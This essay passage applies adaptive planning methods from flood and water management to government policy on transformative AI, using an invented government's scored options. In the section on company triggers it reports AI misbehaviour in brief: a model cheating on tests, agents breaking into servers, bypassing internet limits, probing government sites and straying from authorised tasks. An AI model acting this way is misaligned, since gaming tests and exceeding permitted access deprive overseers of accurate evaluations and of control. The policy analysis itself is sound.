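A stronger reply is that planners can return to probabilities once they know the conditions under which each plan fails. On the Colorado, analysts later worked out that if the chance of a severe decline in the water supply is about 30 per cent, the measures in the study will probably not be enough and the basin will need more radical ones. Officials can discuss whether the chance is above or below 30 per cent more easily than they can agree on a full forecast. The invented ministers likewise only have to decide whether the probability of the Early world is above or below 0.35. That still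 requires a judgement about probability, so people who recommend the method as a way to do without forecasts are promising too much.

### The danger of choosing weak measures

A measure that helps in every future may not help much in any of them. It may even be popular for that reason, since few people oppose a policy that burdens them only slightly. In the Colorado River basin, the package that most parties could agree on was also the one less able to prevent shortages.

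Suppose the invented government decides to wait but hires a small team of AI experts, which adds two points in every world, so waiting now scores 12, 52 and 92. Because the team is useful on any timeline, the ministers should certainly hire it. But even with the team, waiting reaches an expected value of 50 only if the probability of the Early world is at most 0.375, compared with 0.35 before, and if the Early world comes, the country scores 12 instead of 10.

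Strictly speaking, such a plan fails the test of robust decision making, which requires the result to be good enough across the futures, even if each measure improves it a little. The danger is greater when planning is looser and a committee collects the measures nobody objects to and calls the list robust. Sarma and colleagues do not go that far. They would have governments first adopt the measures that suit any timeline and keep the stronger, date-dependent ones under review. The experts hired today may also be worth more than two points if they allow the government to bring in strict licensing quickly, with rules that work, once there is better reason to think licensing is needed.

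## Plans that change as evidence arrives

A government that hires AI experts now so that it can introduce licensing quickly later has part of an adaptive plan. To complete the plan, it would have to state in advance what it will watch for and how it will respond. Governments eventually revise most policies, but often in a hurry and after something has gone wrong. An adaptive plan lets them prepare revisions while there is still time to debate them.

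### The parts of an adaptive plan

Water managers have also done much of the work on adaptive planning. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two existing planning methods and tried out the result on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

Planners start with some actions that carry out the policy and others that keep later choices open. They then choose signposts, which are facts such as the sea level that they will monitor to see whether the plan is still working. A trigger is a signpost value at which they have agreed to start a review or an action. Each trigger needs a prepared response, from a small correction to a reassessment of the whole plan. Planners can also set review dates in case something important happens that no signpost measures.

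To find out which responses they will need, planners work out the conditions under which each action stops being good enough. Haasnoot and colleagues call these conditions the action's tipping point, and the time when they occur its sell-by date. A dike that can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise has the same tipping point however fast the sea rises, but its sell-by date might be 2060 or 2110, depending on the speed. Planners only need a rough date, such as about 50 years from now, and no sooner than 40 or later than 60.

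The planners then draw the possible sequences of actions in a diagram like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and interchange stations show where planners can switch to another line. In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can choose from four actions to replace it. Two of them last the rest of the century, and one needs replacing after about five years. The fourth also lasts the rest of the century except in one scenario, where planners will have to switch again. A government might still choose the fourth because it is cheap, and it would know which scenario to watch for.

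For the Rhine delta, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that existing policies would be adequate for about 30 years and that improving them would add about ten more. They present the case as an illustration and made many simplifying assumptions. They also acknowledge that following a plan for decades would not prove that the method works, because nobody could see what a different plan would have achieved in the same place.

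### London's flood defences

Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's plan for protecting London from flooding for the rest of the century, is one of the best-known adaptive plans in use. The city already has the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London that close to keep out storm tides, but its designers expected it to last only until 2030.

The planners began with the defences rather than a climate forecast. Reeder and Ranger explain in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that the team first worked out how far the water could rise before each part of the system failed, and which measures could deal with each failure. The table lists the thresholds from *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) beside the plan's deadlines. An "extreme level" is a height, measured from the British reference level, that the water has a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching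 in any year.

| Signpost | Threshold | What has to be ready | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Extreme level at Southend, on the coast | 5.24 metres | Higher defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Barrier closures | 50 a year on average | Higher defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Extreme level at the barrier | 6.5 metres | An improved or new barrier | 2070 | 2070 |

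The limit of 50 closures comes from the barrier's own staff and from reliability studies by outside engineers, according to the Environment Agency. Closing the gates more often would leave too little time to maintain them.

The team first used a worst case in which extreme water levels would rise by 4.2 metres by 2100. Scientists later cut this to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 0.9 metres. Reeder and Ranger report that the plan's near-term recommendations stayed the same. Every option began with maintaining the existing defences and then raising those downstream, so the planners did not yet need to know which scenario was right.

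The Environment Agency checks its signposts every five years and updates the plan every ten. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that new projections may change the deadlines but not the heights that the defences must reach. The thresholds therefore remain useful even if the water reaches them earlier or later than forecast.

The first full update showed that the planners had underestimated how long planning and approval would take. Sea levels had risen about as fast as the plan expected, so *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) found no reason to change the barrier's 2070 deadline. But the deadline for choosing what to build moved from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also raised the time allowed for planning the downstream work from five years to 10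 to 15 years.

### Paying to keep options open

The Environment Agency has seven options for the barrier, and until it chooses one, it will need rights to land for all of them. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, so the agency will have to secure expensive sites that it may never use.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this can be sensible in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a planner can drain a marsh for farming now or decide next year. Draining is permanent. It would bring a gain of 2 this year, and a later gain, *x*, that will turn out to be either +6 or −6 with equal probability, depending on how much people come to value the marsh. She will know which by next year. The expected values are

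drain now: 2 + E[x] = 2 + 0 = 2

decide next year: E[max(x, 0)] = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.

A planner who ignores what she will learn later compares draining now, worth 2, with never draining, worth nothing, and drains. She would do better to wait, even though she would lose this year's gain and isn't especially averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should count the loss of later options against any irreversible step.

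This reasoning favours whichever choice is easier to undo, although opponents of AI regulation sometimes use a similar argument for waiting. A parliament can repeal a licensing law, although companies that have moved abroad may not return. Nobody can recall a powerful AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The argument also depends on the planner learning something in time, and a planner who won't should drain the marsh immediately.

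Technology makes this last condition hard to meet. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a young technology is easy to change, but people can't yet foresee which changes it will need. He recalled that an early British commission on the motor car thought its most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time a technology's harms are clear, so much of the economy depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

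Haasnoot and colleagues summarise Collingridge's advice as making decisions that can be corrected, monitoring the effects extensively and remaining flexible. For AI, a government can address both sides of the dilemma. Testing systems before release would provide some of the evidence earlier, and preparing legal powers in advance would speed up late action. Neither measure would help much with a harm as unexpected as traffic was to the people worried about dust.

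### Enough warning

An adaptive plan works only if its signposts give enough notice. The condition is

warning time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

Warning time is the period between when a signpost could first show a problem coming and when the response must be in place. Deciding on a response can take longer than carrying it out. After a catastrophic flood in 1953, it took until the late 1960s to choose a site for the Thames Barrier. Construction began in 1974, about two thirds of the way through the 31 years between the flood and the barrier's opening in 1984.

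When planners are unsure when a problem will arrive, they have to decide sooner. In a diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, planners predict when a signpost will reach its threshold and count back the years they need for planning and construction. If the prediction has a margin of error, they count back from the earliest date in that range.

London may already be short of time. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. A new one could take up to 30 years to build, so work would have to start between 2020 and 2030, but the plan allows until 2040 just to choose a design. The officials also expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the upstream defences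 meant to prevent this. The count of closures revealed the problem, while the sea-level signpost had given no cause for alarm. The officials may be too pessimistic, and the Environment Agency is still assessing its options. Even so, the plan may be a decade or more late, although it is well funded and the danger is slow and closely measured.

AI systems change much faster than the sea. Suppose the invented government thinks the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. As its trigger it chooses tasks of one working week, or 40 hours. The danger is log₂(2,000/40) ≈ 5.6 doublings beyond the trigger, which gives 23 months of warning if METR's time horizon doubles every four months and 40 if it doubles every seven. The ministers' own delays, in months, might be as follows:

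| | Starting from nothing | With trained staff and a law ready |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detect that AI has reached the trigger | 6 | 6 |
| Decide what to do | 18 | 3 |
| Put it into effect | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 48 | 15 |

At either pace, a government that has prepared acts in time and one that starts from nothing is too late. But METR's present tests are unreliable above 16 hours, so officials might not notice when a system reached 40 hours. If they noticed a year late, even the prepared government would need 27 months and would be too late at the faster pace. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow, and governments will need to follow several indicators almost continuously.

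### A third plan for the invented government

The ministers could therefore consider a third plan. They would hire and train AI testers immediately and pass a law creating licensing powers that would take effect only if AI systems reached a stated trigger. The plan's invented scores are 55 in the Early world, 65 in the Middle world and 80 in the Late world.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value, short forecast | Expected value, long forecast |
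|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict licensing now | 70 | 60 | 20 | 57 | 37 |
| Waiting for demonstrated harm | 10 | 50 | 90 | 38 | 70 |
| Capacity now, licensing on standby | 55 | 65 | 80 | 63 | 73 |

In the Early world, the standby plan does somewhat worse than licensing now because the rules start later. In the Late world, the country pays for testers it hardly needs. In the Middle world, the standby plan does better than either alternative because officials write the detailed rules after seeing what the technology can do.

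The standby plan has the highest expected value under both forecasts, so the two groups of forecasters no longer have to agree. It also has the highest minimum score, 55, and the smallest maximum regret, 15. The ministers would choose it under any of the rules that had conflicted on licensing and waiting.

So far the trigger has worked perfectly. Suppose instead that in the Early world officials miss it with probability *m*, and that the country then scores 10, as if it had simply waited. The expected values become

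short forecast: 63 − 0.5 × (55 − 10) × m = 63 − 22.5m

long forecast: 73 − 0.1 × (55 − 10) × m = 73 − 4.5m.

On the short forecast, strict licensing is better once *m* exceeds 6/22.5, or about 27 per cent. On the long forecast, waiting is better only if *m* exceeds 67 per cent. The cautious rules also give different results. If the ministers treat an early arrival with a missed trigger as a possible future, the standby plan has a minimum of 10, and strict licensing is again the maximin choice.

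Triggers can also go off without good reason. Suppose a false alarm in the Late world brings in strict licensing and cuts the score from 80 to 20. If this happens with probability *f*, the plan loses another 0.2 × 60 × *f* = 12*f* points on the short forecast and 0.6 × 60 × *f* = 36*f* on the long one. With no misses at all, a false-alarm rate above about 8 per cent would make waiting the better choice on the long forecast. Officials who make the trigger more sensitive will have fewer misses but more false alarms:

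| Trigger | Missed in Early | False alarm in Late | Short forecast (licensing scores 57) | Long forecast (waiting scores 70) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive | 10% | 20% | 58.4 | 65.4 |
| Reluctant | 40% | 2% | 53.8 | 70.5 |
| Accurate | 15% | 5% | 59.0 | 70.5 |

People who believe the short forecast should prefer the sensitive trigger to the reluctant one, and those who believe the long forecast should prefer the reluctant one. The standby plan outperforms the alternatives under both forecasts only with the accurate trigger. Ministers who hoped to end their disagreement about dates may repeat it when they decide how sensitive the trigger should be.

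The standby plan therefore still depends on a forecast, but of warning signs rather than the date when transformative AI will arrive. This forecast is easier to check in some respects, because every few months testers can find out whether their methods detect an ability they already know a system has. But nobody has observed the lead-up to a transformative system, so nobody knows how often the signs would appear in time. Signs are also most likely to be missed in the Early world, where everything happens fastest. An ability could emerge between two rounds of tests, a company could keep its results to itself, or a system could cheat so much that its score means little, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

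### How AI companies have used their triggers

The AI companies' plans already set triggers for adding safeguards or holding back releases. Anthropic uses AI safety levels, OpenAI uses thresholds called High and Critical, and Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels. Mengesha considers the triggers effective within each company, but points out that each covers a single type of hazard. No single trigger would fully cover an AI-assisted cyberattack that disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems.

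He also describes the policies as firm commitments to halt or hold back a system that lacks the required safeguards. This is no longer true of Anthropic's policy. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the change removes the pledge in close races, where it mattered most.

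Anthropic did stop some work later that year. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A company can evidently pause without having pledged to, but outsiders then can't know when it will.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system has reached a threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic acknowledged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements may be true, but Anthropic wanted to release the model and also decided where the threshold lay.

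OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks is a better example of a trigger that led to action. On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical system. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

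OpenAI thus acted on suspicion without waiting for proof, which is how a sensitive trigger should work. The designation changed the terms of Astra's release but did not prevent it, and OpenAI began the rollout two days later. The designation also came seven weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a test. A capability threshold is meant to show what a system can do, but the break-in also depended on whether OpenAI could contain its systems.

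Later decisions followed incidents and test results more than capability thresholds. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's limits on internet access. The company then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents of agents probing American government sites. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI was willing to stop, but an outsider who had read only its capability thresholds would probably not have foreseen these decisions.

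### Should a trigger act automatically?

Sarma and colleagues doubt that preset "trip wires" lead governments to act. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to remain hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute a threshold's importance when a system reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments and give people a shared vocabulary, without committing anyone to a particular response.

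They do want triggers for reassessment. If AI could complete software projects of several weeks unaided, or if more than half of AI research were substantially automated, they think planners would have to revise any plans that assume transformative AI will arrive late. For dangerous abilities, they want governments to respond when a system first has the ability rather than when it goes on sale. A model that can help design a pathogen is already a concern before its developer releases it. Officials therefore need access to systems before release, or they will learn too late that a trigger has been met.

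The history that Sarma and colleagues describe shows that an impressive AI result won't produce a policy by itself. It is weaker evidence against binding triggers than it seems, because governments had not committed to act when AI passed a bar examination. Their inaction therefore does not show that they would have ignored such a commitment.

Reviews alone may also leave a government stuck in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If governments act before they understand a risk, they may entrench measures that work badly, but if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. A review that ends with a request for more evidence is in effect a decision to wait.

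*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes if-then rules for public institutions in response to the dilemma. Certain abilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. The paper also proposes reviewing the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework, but automatic rules clearly do better on the timing condition because they leave almost nothing to decide after the trigger.

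A parliament could put such rules into law so that companies know what to expect. A company that added safeguards would then know that its rivals had to do the same, which would answer Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the danger began, even though they preferred to cooperate. A legal trigger would remove some of companies' uncertainty about what the others will do, though it would not tell them where the real danger begins.

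The main difficulty is choosing what to measure. Xavier notes that a rule based only on the computing power used in training would miss systems that improve through later adjustments or by using more computing power when they answer. Companies might also design their systems or tests to stay just below the rule's threshold. False alarms do lasting damage because, according to Mengesha, they erode the rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

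A lawmaker can make false alarms less harmful by choosing a milder automatic response. The trigger could start one year of temporary licensing, during which the regulator must either renew it or publish its reasons for letting it lapse. Suppose a false alarm in the Late world would then do ten points of harm instead of 60. On the long forecast, and ignoring misses, the standby plan would beat waiting as long as false alarms occurred less than 50 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent under permanent licensing. The ministers could therefore use a much more sensitive trigger, which would miss fewer early arrivals.

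Parliament could still weaken or postpone the trigger, as the European Union did in 2026 with some duties in its AI Act. But legislators would need a public vote to do so, whereas a company can change its policy by publishing a new version.

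## How planners' place in time affects their authority

If a parliament passes a standby licensing law in 2026, it may not be triggered until 2040. Most of the legislators who voted for the law will have left office by then, and some of the company founders it binds will have been too young to vote in 2026. Those founders could accept that the law is well designed and still object that nobody had the right to impose it on them. The strength of their objection depends partly on the planners' temporal conditions: how long they hold office, how long they have left to decide, whether their lives overlap with those of the people affected, and how much control they have over their successors.

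### A good plan and the right to adopt it

Legitimacy is a body's right to make decisions that bind others, and it is separate from the quality of those decisions. Suppose the invented country's best AI experts locked the ministers out of their offices and imposed the standby plan, which scored well on both forecasts. The plan would still be good, but the experts would have no right to impose it. An elected parliament that passed a clumsy licensing law after a fair debate would have the right to impose that law, and companies would have some reason to obey it until parliament repealed it.

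Philosophers disagree about what gives a state the right to govern. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, describe three common answers. A state may need the consent of the people it governs, laws that it can justify to every reasonable person among them, or a fair democratic procedure. All three are hard to apply to long-range plans because future people cannot consent, nobody can ask them which reasons they accept, and they have no vote.

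A fourth answer bases authority on results. The philosopher Allen Buchanan holds that a state is legitimate if it meets minimal standards of justice, and Barrett and Schmidt point out that people who care most about the far future could demand that a state also provide for later generations. Santos Campos (2024), in *The Semi-Future Democracy*, objects that if legitimacy came from results, a democracy would lose its right to govern whenever it failed to produce the best ones. He cites a comparison in which democracies have done better so far, with 75 per cent of them counted as long-term in outlook, against 37 per cent of autocracies. But an autocracy such as China might improve its record, and he does not want the case for democracy to depend on the latest figures.

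Results are an even weaker basis for authority over transformative AI, because planners have to act before there are any. If a minister claims the right to license AI companies because licensing will prevent a disaster, that claim relies on the forecast that people dispute.

### Short terms of office

Officials who will soon leave office have little reason to make sacrifices for benefits that arrive later. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, calls democracy's bias towards the living "presentism" and traces it to four sources. People prefer what is near to what is distant. Representatives are supposed to respond to citizens, who judge laws by how the laws affect them. Officials hold power for a limited time and want results within that time. And older voters are numerous enough to win treatment that favours them over the young.

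The oldest surviving Greek law on stone, from Dreros in Crete, bars a man who has served as *kosmos*, a high official, from serving again for ten years. Santos Campos uses this law to introduce what he calls the democratic temporal puzzle. A democracy governs for an indefinite future, but its officials must keep handing over power. It is unclear whether they can prioritize the distant future without weakening the limits on office that make the system democratic.

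Suppose that ministers in the invented country serve for five years and that training AI inspectors costs 5 points during that time. The inspectors save 20 points if transformative AI arrives within 20 years. On the long forecast, the chance of that is 0.4, so the country expects to save 0.4 × 20 = 8 points and should pay for the training. But the chance of arrival during a minister's term is only 0.1, so a minister who cares only about her own term expects to save 2 points and refuses. On the short forecast, the chance of arrival during her term is 0.5, so she expects to save 10 points and pays for the training out of self-interest.

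The forecast of when transformative AI will arrive therefore affects which problem is most pressing. If it will probably arrive within one term, ministers have strong reason to act, and the danger is that they will do so before anyone has had time to object. If it is decades away, ministers may neglect it, or they may make decisions for people who cannot yet object.

Thompson also sees some merit in presentism. Democracies are less willing than other states to sacrifice living citizens to a distant goal, which protects people from visionaries and zealots. A minister who wanted to impose great hardship now for the sake of AI policy in 2060 would first have to answer to voters. Presentism also does less harm when today's voters will live to see the results. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney distinguishes a government's failure to protect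 the long-term interests of its present citizens from its failure to meet its responsibilities to later generations. Someone who is 30 in 2026 will be 64 in 2060 and can demand protection for her own old age, while people born after 2060 need others to demand protection for them.

### People who are not yet here

Düvel and Schmidt (2026) argue in *The obligation to long-term governance* that governments owe future people protection. Future people will have basic rights, which some long-term problems threaten. In some cases, only consistent action over many years can protect those rights. If such action is feasible and proportionate, a liberal democracy must take it, even though this limits present voters' freedom to act in their own interests. The feasibility condition matters for AI because nobody has shown that a licensing law passed in 2026 would protect anyone in 2080. The argument therefore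 gives clearer support to a duty to find out what would work than to any particular law.

Such a duty leaves open whether a present government *rules* future people and so owes them a legitimate procedure as well as decent treatment. Barrett and Schmidt report that Tyler John and Ludvig Beckman disagree about this. John argues that whatever makes legitimacy necessary among the living, such as coercion or domination, also exists between generations. Beckman replies that we cannot rule future people because they can repeal our laws. His reply is convincing for an ordinary licensing law, but less so for the release of a powerful AI model that nobody can recall, or for a decision to let AI systems run institutions that people then cannot do without.

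Santos Campos tests claims that people today govern or represent future people by applying them to us, the future people of the past. We can ask, for example, whether medieval landlords governed us, or whether a dictator who spoke about his nation's future represented us. His students usually disagree about the answers, even when they all agree that people have moral duties to later generations. The test relies on intuition and proves nothing by itself, but it is a good reason to be wary when a parliament claims to represent the citizens of 2150. His own solution, which he calls the semi-future, is a new form of presentism. Planners for transformative AI can often use a modest time frame too, since a child born in 2026 will be 34 in 2060.

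For people further in the future, Thompson proposes a narrower duty. Present citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process and leave their successors at least as much control over collective decisions as they have now. They can do this without guessing what people in 2100 will want. This duty also avoids the non-identity problem. Large policies affect which children are born, so people born after a bad policy cannot easily say that it made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. The duty avoids this problem because protecting democratic institutions does not depend on who will use them.

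Under Thompson's principle, parliament could create a licensing agency that later legislators can reform, but could not give three companies permanent and exclusive rights to build advanced AI, even if that made AI safer. The principle favors neither licensing nor waiting, because later parliaments could reverse either. But it becomes a reason not to wait if a company or an AI system might meanwhile gain so much power that parliament could no longer control it.

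### Binding successors

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no right to burden it for later ones. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. Under this rule, an AI licensing law passed in 2026 would lapse in 2045.

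Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements, and that the dead may fairly leave them part of the cost. He also feared that if all laws expired together, nobody would be sure of their property and factions would fight over every renewal. He thought it was enough for people to tacitly accept a law they could repeal.

Jefferson's rule also fails by its own standard. Shai Agmon, writing in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2016), points out that the rule leaves two groups under laws they never agreed to: those who voted against and those who came of age after the vote. In a country with equal numbers of people at every age from 18 to 80, the second group, aged 18 to 36, would make up 30 per cent of adults just before a renewal.

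In the same issue, Iñigo González-Ricoy separates two worries about laws that are hard to change. The first is that circumstances may change so that the law no longer serves people's interests. The second is that, even if it still serves them, people have lost some of their ability to choose the rules they live under. An AI law written in general terms, such as a duty to keep systems under human control, would stay useful longer than one that names a quantity of computing power, because courts could adapt it. This eases the first worry but hardly affects the second, since unelected judges would do the adapting.

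In reply to the second worry, González-Ricoy considers the argument that a constitution is a form of precommitment. A man gives his phone to a friend and asks him to keep it if the man gets drunk and wants to call his former wife. When the friend refuses to return it, few would say the friend has violated the man's freedom, because the man decided when he was better able to judge. On this view, a constitution may restrain later politicians if citizens adopted it under better conditions than everyday politics offers. These might include a convention of citizens chosen by lot, paid time to deliberate and a referendum with a minimum turnout.

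The analogy has a weakness, because the drunk man is the same person who gave away the phone, while the voters of 2045 are mostly different people who may have better judgment than we do and know far more about AI. The defence better justifies restraining officials than restraining voters. González-Ricoy gives the example of Chile's Supreme Court, which in 1997 relied on a constitutional right to an unpolluted environment to strike down the government's approval of a 350-million-dollar logging project. The court held that the right also protected future generations. He contrasts this with the debt limit that Spain added to its constitution in 2011, which parliament drafted in August, when most citizens were on holiday, and adopted with little discussion and no referendum.

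Few governments could claim to be making AI policy under especially good conditions. Forecasters disagree by decades, and companies hold much of the evidence. An ordinary law that the next parliament can amend by simple majority is therefore easier to defend than a constitutional clause, though it gives companies less certainty.

### Values that change

A plan's aims can become outdated as well as its facts. The framers of the American constitution protected the slave trade, which later generations saw as a moral wrong. Philosophers use the term "value lock-in" for a set of values becoming fixed for a very long time. *Prognostic uncertainty and accountability, moral uncertainty and 'value lock-in'* (Hainz, 2025) treats it as one of three problems that long-term planners face because of what they cannot know. AI could make this problem worse. Barrett and Schmidt mention that an AGI might become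 so powerful that the goals its makers gave it are fixed for the long term. The makers' place in time would then matter greatly, because the prejudices of their decade would have no natural end.

Planners cannot keep their values out of the plan. Michael Rose, the third contributor to the Intergenerational Justice Review issue, argues that full self-determination for future generations is impossible and that asking for it is self-contradictory. He recommends "reflective paternalism", under which the living take future generations' interests into account and make sure that the constitution provides for democratic self-government. If a parliament passes no AI law, it still affects the future, because companies will then choose the values their systems follow. Parliament can keep those choices reversible, for instance by requiring that public bodies be able to replace any AI system they rely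 on.

Planners may also mistake their own outlook for everybody's. Böhnert (2025), in *Whose future?*, criticises experts on long-term governance for writing about what "we" know and what "we" may lose, as if all people shared one future. Drawing on Ludwik Fleck, a theorist of knowledge, he argues that an expert community learns to see certain problems and comes to regard other people's concerns as irrelevant. He cites critics of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example, who say it has marginalised Indigenous knowledge and often gives local communities only a symbolic role.

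The forecasters who advise governments on AI have similar outlooks. They measure the length of software tasks, but a nurse or a translator might have chosen to measure something else. Böhnert mostly raises questions and gives no rule for deciding when a planner has heard from enough people. The lack of a rule is manageable if transformative AI is 30 years away, because planners can consult new people at each review, but if it is three years away, they will have to stop consulting at some point and decide.

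### When there is no time to deliberate

Much of the advice on long-range planning assumes that planners have time. Sardo, Kuppler and Scheer (2025), in *Navigating the future*, summarise a framework that Scheer and colleagues developed for problems lasting at least a generation, or about 25 years. It has four elements:

- reflexivity, which means continually questioning the plan's own aims and assumptions;
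- anticipation, which means exploring possible futures again and again;
- adaptation, which means readjusting decisions while keeping the ability to act;
- deliberation, which includes running small experiments and learning from them.

Transformative AI would clearly count as such a problem in the Late world. In the Early world, a government would probably not finish even one round of experiments before transformative AI arrived.

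In these circumstances ministers may claim that the emergency entitles them to skip ordinary procedure. Barrett and Schmidt set out the underlying argument that when enough is at stake, considerations such as legitimacy give way to doing the most good. On this argument, because decisions that affect the long-term future have enormous stakes, a government making them should do whatever is best for that future. Ross Mittiga goes further, arguing that in a severe enough emergency, measures that would normally be illegitimate become legitimate, and he applies this to climate change.

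Barrett and Schmidt expect most theorists to reject this. Many agree that a state can lose its legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think that it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. They also worry that a government in a permanent state of emergency might abuse its powers or entrench bad values. For AI, this worry seems decisive against a general exemption. The stakes of AI policy will be high for as long as the technology keeps improving, so a government that could suspend ordinary procedure whenever the stakes were high would never have to restore it.

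*Just Out of Our Reach* (Andersson, 2024) describes a related argument from the political theorist Jonathan White's book *In the Long Run*. White thinks that emergencies damage democracy because people concentrate on the present, whereas representation takes time and needs a long horizon. He also connects a long-term outlook with the willingness to accept defeat and hand over power. A party that expects many more elections can accept losing one. Its leaders have less reason to give up power if they believe that transformative AI will arrive before the next election and leave nothing for later elections to decide.

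Andersson objects that emergencies differ. Climate change requires urgent action, while the rise of fascism requires the patient protection of institutions, and governments that managed acute crises between the world wars sometimes laid the foundations of later democracies. She adds that problems become emergencies when nobody deals with them in time. She agrees with White that claims about the future serve political interests, since describing the future as open or closed helps different parts of the political spectrum. For example, an AI executive who describes AGI by 2028 as inevitable suggests that voters have nothing left to decide.

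The invented government can estimate how much it would lose by following ordinary procedure. Suppose a licensing bill takes 18 months in parliament and a decree takes three. If the chance of an early arrival is spread evenly over five years, the chance that transformative AI arrives during the extra 15 months is 0.5 × 15/60 = 12.5 per cent on the short forecast and 2.5 per cent on the long one. Licensing is worth 60 points more than waiting in the Early world, so the expected loss from the delay is 7.5 points on the short forecast and 1.5 on the long one. Both are much smaller than the 60 points a minister might mention in a speech, and bad drafting in a rushed law could easily lose more than the delay would.

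In some cases there really is no time, for instance if an AI system is breaking into hospitals. A government could then reasonably act first, under conditions like these:

- ordinary procedure would clearly finish too late;
- a court or a committee of parliament, and not only the body that gains the powers, has examined the evidence;
- the powers cover only the named danger, and the government avoids steps that cannot be undone;
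- the powers end on a fixed date unless parliament votes to renew them;
- an independent inquiry later reviews what the government did, with access to the evidence it used.

The second condition is particularly important when the emergency has only been forecast. A government that could declare an emergency based on a forecast might have given itself new powers within days of METR's report on Anthropic, even though outsiders could not check the report's key evidence.

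Expiry dates on emergency powers have a mixed record. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, with votes every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers, and most of those powers ended two years later. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date guarantees another decision when people are calmer, but the legislature can then make the powers permanent.

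### Five years of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test because its authors used ordinary procedure throughout, while the technology changed and one parliament replaced another. These are its main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes rules for general-purpose models |
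| June 2024 | Voters elect a new European Parliament |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus, which delays some of the duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
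| 2 December 2027 | New start date for duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

More than five years passed between the proposal and the power to enforce rules on general-purpose models, the kind most likely to lead to transformative AI. That is enough time for the hypothetical Early world to run from start to finish. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles nine times in that period, about a 500-fold increase.

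Yet the slow procedure also improved the law. The Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by their intended use and had no specific duties for general-purpose models. A decree in 2021 would have left out the systems that soon worried people most. The legislators could add such duties because they were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared.

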